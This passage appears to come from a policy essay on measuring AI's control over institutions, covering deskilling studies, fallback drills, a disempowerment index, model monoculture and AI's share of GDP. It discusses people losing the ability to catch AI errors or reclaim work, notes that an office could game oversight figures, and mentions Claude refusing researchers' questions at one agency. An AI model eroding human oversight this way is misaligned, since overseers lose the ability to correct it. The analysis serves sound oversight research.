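Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters for reversibility because people might drop a bad habit within days of losing the AI, but would need training to recover a lost skill.

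A Norwegian trial came closer to testing this because it took the AI away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
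|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance after the AI was removed differed significantly from its performance before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided work was measured. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

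In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Three years of ordinary practice could also have masked some loss of skill.

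Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose their skills quickly and permanently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. But the doctors in all three studies still performed colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only highlighted areas on the screen. An official whose AI system decides entire claims doesn't get that practice, so her skills could fade much faster.

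### Whether newcomers acquire them

Even if experienced staff kept all their skills, they would eventually retire. An office could then take its work back only if newer staff had learned to do it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment with 52 programmers to test how AI affects learning. They gave the programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

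Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people would most need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

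Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect the programmers' curiosity rather than how they used the assistant. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict longer-term skill.

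Two other studies had similar findings. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when asking cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the teams of two elite contests. The study attributes this exception to the contests' qualifying process, which requires skill without AI and so screens out people who let AI replace their practice. An employer could similarly use an AI-free exam to count the staff who can still do the work.

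Existing data on AI use won't show how many people could still do the work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use at work show how people apply skills they already have, but not whether the next generation is learning them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. A bank could therefore report rising output per loan officer for years while the number of officers able to assess credit unaided fell as officers retired.

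### What happens when a system disappears

Bans and outages can test reversibility more directly than experiments on skill, because people lose the system whether or not they have prepared. In an early case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose, so the recovery is weak evidence that people could work without AI. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few institutions could have come to depend on it.

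Outages are usually much shorter. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A benefits office could have waited that long, but an emergency service could not. An office that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both at once, because both relied on Cloudflare.

The US Defense Department's withdrawal from Claude was much longer and better documented. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the US Congress, Harris and Cho report that the military and national security agencies had used Claude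 for tasks such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than half a year, even with a very large budget and several alternative suppliers. By 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, six and a half months after the order, the move was still unfinished and officials expected to complete it by October, according to Brandi Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

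The work passed to other AI systems. We can therefore learn a good deal from the episode about the department's dependence on Anthropic, but very little about its dependence on AI. An organisation can measure the two separately by timing how long it takes to switch to another supplier's system and how long it takes to resume the work without AI. A bank might need two weeks to switch suppliers and two years to do without AI. Signing contracts with more suppliers would shorten only the time needed to switch, and might make managers less willing to pay for staff who can do the work without AI.

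### Who can order it

The Defense Department's case also shows how uncertain the legal power to remove a system can be. The department had acted against Anthropic under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that its action under one of them was unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld its action under the other. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the second law required only that the defence secretary's decision be reasonable, not that he show bad intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

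Withdrawing an AI system can also harm the companies that use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and operational disruption unless Anthropic wins its case.

The president's instruction had much less effect outside the military. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that by late October, Anthropic said weekly users of its government product had increased about eightfold since February, and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, had agreed a 40% discount on Claude. The user figures include state and local bodies, and nobody has independently verified them. Still, a measure of legal power should record whether organisations carry out an order as well as who may give it.

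A foreign government may also hold that power. Harris and Cho write that the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. A tax office outside the US that had built its work around either model would have had no say in those decisions.

### A fallback drill for a benefits office

A *fallback drill*, in which staff do the work without the system for a set period, could measure dependence on AI before an emergency does. Suppose a benefits office receives 600 claims each working day, and its AI system normally decides them the same day. Forty officials can still decide claims by hand, at eight a day each. They need five days to reopen the old software, regain access to records and prepare letters. The backlog is

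backlog = A × T − n × c × (T − S)

where A is the number of claims arriving per day, T the number of working days since the system stopped, n the number of officials, c the claims each decides per day, and S the days they need to get started. After thirty working days, 18,000 claims have arrived and the officials have decided 40 × 8 × 25 = 8,000 of them, which leaves 10,000.

| Situation | Claims decided in 30 days | Share of output kept | Backlog |
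|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 8,000 | 44% | 10,000 |
| Officials are out of practice and decide six a day | 6,000 | 33% | 12,000 |
| Getting started takes 15 days instead of five | 4,800 | 27% | 13,200 |
| The office has 80 trained officials | 16,000 | 89% | 2,000 |

In the first situation, someone who applies on the thirtieth day has 10,000 claims ahead of her. If the office decides claims in order, she will wait more than six weeks. The office would need 75 officials just to keep up with new claims. If it added 45 officials on the thirty-first day and they worked as fast as the others, the 85 officials would reduce the backlog by 80 claims a day and clear it in 125 working days.

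The office could protect the people most at risk by deciding their claims first. If 200 of the 600 daily claims come from people with no other income, the officials can decide all of those each day and have time for 120 more, which would clear the urgent claims left over from the first five days in about nine days. The other claimants would wait much longer, but nobody would go without food because the software had stopped. A drill should therefore report the share of urgent output kept as well as the overall share.

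Stopping the system for a month to test the staff would harm claimants. The office could instead send a random tenth of claims to four randomly chosen officials for thirty days and multiply the results by ten. Other officials would then check a sample of those decisions without knowing who had made them. This check is needed because a team that decides eight claims a day and gets three wrong hasn't kept the function going.

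Even a careful drill of this kind would give an optimistic result. The four officials could ask colleagues for help, and the office's other software would still be running. In a real withdrawal, the same forty people would also have to answer calls from thousands of claimants asking where their money was.

Repeating the drill every year would show whether the office was losing its ability to take the work back. If the same forty officials decided eight claims a day in the first year, seven in the second and five in the third, the office's capacity would have fallen by more than a third, even though its staff numbers and the share of claims decided by the AI had stayed the same.

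## Combining the indicators into one measure

A government that ran fallback drills, planted errors and counted automated decisions would have several figures for each office. Voters and ministers might reasonably prefer a single number for how much control has passed to AI, but that number would be hard to interpret, even though it is easy to calculate.

### A simple index

For each function, one can multiply AI's share of the decisions by the share of its errors that people fail to correct, and then take a weighted average:

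index = sum over functions of weight × AI's share of decisions × (1 − catch rate)

The weights add up to 1. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Function | AI's share of decisions | Catch rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Benefits | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| National strategy | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

In content moderation, AI makes 90% of the decisions and people miss 70% of its errors. So in about 63% of cases, AI makes the decision and people would miss an error if it made one.

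With equal weights, the index is 33%. Someone who cares most about national strategy might choose weights of 0.1 for moderation, 0.2 for benefits and 0.7 for strategy, which gives 14%. Other weights could produce anything from 0.4% to 63%, even though the AI systems and the work they do stay the same.

The weights can even determine whether the index rises or falls. Suppose a year later moderators catch half of AI's errors, and the government lets AI make 30% of its strategic decisions. With equal weights the index falls from 33% to 29%, but with the other weights it rises from 14% to 16%. Better data wouldn't show which trend is right, because the choice of weights depends on how much each function is thought to matter.

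A panel could at least make this value judgement openly. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes an index of the power held by AI companies and other groups. Experts would design it using a version of the Delphi method, in which they answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The proposed panel includes technology companies, so some of the organisations whose power the index measures would help to design it.

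Any weighted average also lets a good score offset a bad one. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) rates how 135 countries govern AI and acknowledges that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well on other dimensions. Publishing the worst function's score next to the average would make a bad score harder to overlook.

### What the index leaves out

The index does not measure agenda control. If AI cuts a hundred proposals to three and a town council picks one, the index records AI's share of the decisions as zero.

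It also ignores reversibility. If their catch rates were equal, the benefits office that automated 95% of its claims would score 19 times as high as the one that automated 5%, even though only the second office is unable to take the work back from AI.

The index also does not compare the outcome with what people would have achieved without AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person that does. It equals what she could have attained alone minus what she attains with an AI adviser, judged by the goals she had at the start, so it is negative if the advice helps her. The model is purely theoretical, and using it would require estimating how well she would have done alone. It also leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes her goals.

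Assessing a whole society would also require identifying who gains. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that AI advice can widen access to expertise and improve poor decisions, so its effects depend on what it is compared with and whose outcomes are considered. An automated benefits office might serve most claimants faster but treat the few with unusual circumstances worse.

### One model in ten agencies

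Another omission is *correlation*, the tendency of systems to fail together. Suppose ten agencies each let AI decide half of their cases. Each model has a 10% chance per year of developing a serious fault, such as rejecting valid claims after an update. In one country the agencies use ten unrelated models, and in another they all use the same one.

| In a given year | Ten models | One model |
|---|---|---|
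| Average number of agencies affected | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agency is affected | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that six or more are affected | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The index is the same in both countries if their agencies have the same catch rates. But when each of the ten agencies uses a different model, the others can usually lend staff to the one in trouble, and people may notice the fault when one agency refuses a claimant whom another accepts. If all ten use the same model, they would all need extra staff at once, and people might take their agreement as confirmation that the refusals were correct.

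Sharing a model can do harm even when the model doesn't malfunction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Intuitively, a second independent assessment may correct the first one's mistake about an applicant, but running the same algorithm again can't. A shared model also spreads the same leanings to everyone who uses it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that a few developers could shift values across a whole population in this way.

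Using one model has advantages too. In the example, the country with one model has no faults in nine years out of ten, and its engineers have only one system to inspect and repair. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that relying on one algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, and find that considerations of agency count both for and against doing so. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that helped to establish the danger.

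A simple way to report correlation would be the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. If all ten agencies use one model, the result is 1, and if each uses its own, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. But products with different names may share training data or an underlying model. In tests on standard datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models with the same training data reliably produced more similar outcomes for individuals. For systems adapted from the same large model, the results were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation. Measuring correlation would therefore require running the same cases through all ten products and counting how often they make the same mistake.

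Agencies could often use different models without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that produce different results for the same person. Cost is the larger obstacle. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems, and federal agencies already use the same service to screen CVs.

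### AI's share of GDP

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposed AI's share of GDP as one measure, and *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a rough estimate of something similar. It treats AI as if it were a separate country that trades with the human economy. This country imports inputs such as electricity, exports its output and invests in training new models.

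Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate US spending on computing for AI by converting the electricity that American data centres use into hours of chip time and multiplying by rental prices. By this method, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They put "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of American GDP. After adjustment for quality, AI GDP grew by roughly 2,600% a year.

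The gap between these two figures comes largely from the price adjustment. The price of AI output at a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 94% a year, so the same money bought about sixteen times as much a year later. Korinek and McKelvey caution that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value. They also had to assume that companies divide their computing power about equally between training models and running them.

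Neither figure measures who decides. Suppose software decides a million benefit claims at one cent each, which costs €10,000. If the price falls by 94% the next year, AI's contribution in money drops to €600 for the same million decisions, although it controls as much as before. Adjusting for quality removes this problem but creates another, because a better model that decides the same million claims would count as more output.

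Official statistics are further behind. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the US accounts have no product category solely for AI, although they distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, where they work, could create a *satellite account*, which gathers activity from several industries, as it did for outdoor recreation. But it would need outside data to separate AI from other products, and new government surveys would take many years. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes adding data on AI investment and use to the national accounts.

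### Dashboards, surveys and audits

The website *Tracking AI Influence* describes itself as a collection of metrics of AI's influence over "important societal functions", including economic and cultural ones. "Influence" can mean presence or control, so each metric on such a dashboard needs to be checked separately for which of the two it measures. A count of AI-written articles, for example, would measure presence, but would not show who chose the subjects or who could have stopped publication.

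*The Agentic Economy* (2026) illustrates how researchers tend to use what is easier to measure. Auditability and people's capacity to override AI are central to its theory, but its global dataset measures neither. It recommends that surveys ask firms which tasks they delegate, whether anyone audits the output, and whether people can contest or override the decisions. EIG (2026), an American policy institute, points out that workers may not know that their specialised software contains AI. Asking about particular decisions would help with this problem too, since workers might well know whether anyone considered the last ten refund requests.

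RAND is developing "agency audits" for new models. These audits would have to test each model within particular working arrangements, because a loan officer can stay in charge while using a model at one bank and be replaced by the same model at another. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, add the composition of decisive coalitions to its measures of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

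### One number, several or only the trend

Kim and colleagues argue that a single index can change policy because people can understand and compare it. They cite the Human Development Index, which broadened economic policymaking beyond income and growth. An index of control might similarly broaden the debate about AI, which is mostly about capability and adoption. The drawback is that a single index makes a contestable judgement about weights look like a measurement. Kim and colleagues list reducing power to one number as a common pitfall, and they want their own index to cover several dimensions.

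A dashboard needs no weights because it shows moderation at 63% and national strategy at 0.4% separately. Readers can see where AI decides and where it doesn't. But they can also pick whichever row suits their argument, and if the rows are mostly adoption figures, they will learn little about disempowerment.

Boudreaux would mainly watch the trend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods from time-series forecasting could detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Constant errors largely cancel out in a trend, so a survey that always misses half of all delegated decisions will still show when delegation doubles. But errors often change, as when the Census Bureau reworded its question and reported use among large firms jumped. A trend without a level can also mislead. AI's share doubles when it goes from 1% to 2% and when it goes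 from 40% to 80%, but the second change leaves people far less time to respond.

The most defensible choice is probably to report a few separate indicators for each function, defined the same way every year. Anyone who wanted a single number could then combine them using their own weights, which they would have to state.

Even a good dashboard can be gamed. The benefits office in the example could require an official to click "approve" on every AI decision and then report AI's share as zero instead of 40%. It could also raise its catch rate by planting only obvious errors. Both tricks would be harder if outside testers chose the cases and designed the errors.

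Missing data can distort the total more than gaming does. If the government keeps its strategic decisions secret, a researcher might drop that function and rescale the other two weights. In the example with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this raises the index from 14% to 45%, because the dropped function had the largest weight and the least AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its methodology, since it relies on public evidence and countries differ in how much they publish.

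People who use an index will also want to know what level is dangerous, but the thresholds proposed so far have little evidence behind them. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, averages four scores into an Autonomy Index: the share of decisions that go ahead without human override, autonomy in execution, real-time adaptation and self-modification. By these definitions a thermostat could score 0.75, more than the 0.65 that Nogay gives smart power grids. Nogay then multiplies the index by a score for how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. A transition occurs when the product passes a threshold, but Nogay doesn't give the threshold a value. Nogay still classes manufacturing, at 0.64, as having made the transition and power grids, at 0.49, as "near" it. Nogay calls all these sector scores illustrative.

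*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives cut-offs for its Dependency Ratio, which compares the AI's performance alone with that of the person and AI together. A ratio between 0.8 and 1 means "AI-dominated". The paper labels these ranges heuristic and applies them to a simulation. A better-founded threshold could come from fallback drills. If offices with fewer than, say, thirty practised officials repeatedly failed to keep urgent payments going in these drills, thirty would be a reasonable warning level for similar offices.

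### Two readings of current trends

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI's effects will be slow and gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly. They expect those effects to be profound, and compare AI to electricity. But before a new capability changes society, developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these steps can go only so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

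On this view, access to AI is a poor guide to its role. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day (GPT-5 later increased their use considerably). Most American doctors use AI, but this includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from letting a chatbot decide. These limits keep people in control, and a more capable model can't remove them because they lie outside the AI system.

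These figures are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. That lag would give institutions a good reason to keep checking agents that do well on average.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did. This weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because a small donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if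 AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Claude leads a growing share of research at Anthropic, which is relevant to that possibility, although people still supervise the work.

The rival reading is that averages hide fast change among the heaviest users. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes the contrast between economic data that look normal and the conviction of people who work in AI that the economy can't stay normal. Korinek and McKelvey explain why the data might miss such a change. Spending on AI is scattered over dozens of industry categories, and most AI output is an intermediate good, which nets out in the calculation of final GDP. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.)

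An average over organisations can understate AI's share of decisions. Suppose AI makes 2% of the decisions in each of 1,000 organisations. In ten of them its share doubles every year for five years, and in the rest it doesn't change. AI's share reaches 64% in those ten, but the average over all organisations rises only from 2% to 2.6%. If those ten make half of all the decisions, AI makes 33% of decisions overall.

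AI laboratories seem to fit this pattern. At Anthropic, there are six hours of interactive agent work for every employee hour. But AI laboratories are an extreme case, so this interpretation needs evidence that banks, insurers or ministries are following them.

| Indicator | If institutions keep diffusion slow | If averages hide fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Rises slowly even among the heaviest users, and most slowly where errors are costly | Rises slowly on average but steeply in the top tenth of organisations |
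| Autonomy of agents | Grows mainly in work that people can undo | Heavy users also stop approving consequential actions in advance |
| Catch rate | Holds up, because liability and professional rules reward checking | Falls first at heavy users, as output outgrows the time for review |
| Reversibility | Drill results stay about the same each year | Recovery takes longer each year, first at heavy users |

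AI's average share of decisions would rise slowly for several years under both readings, so it can't distinguish them. A survey would have to report the top tenth of organisations separately. As well as counting automated decisions there, it would have to measure how often people catch AI's errors and use drills to test whether they can still do the work without it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about speed but right about control if AI's share rose steeply in those organisations while people there still caught its errors and could work without it.
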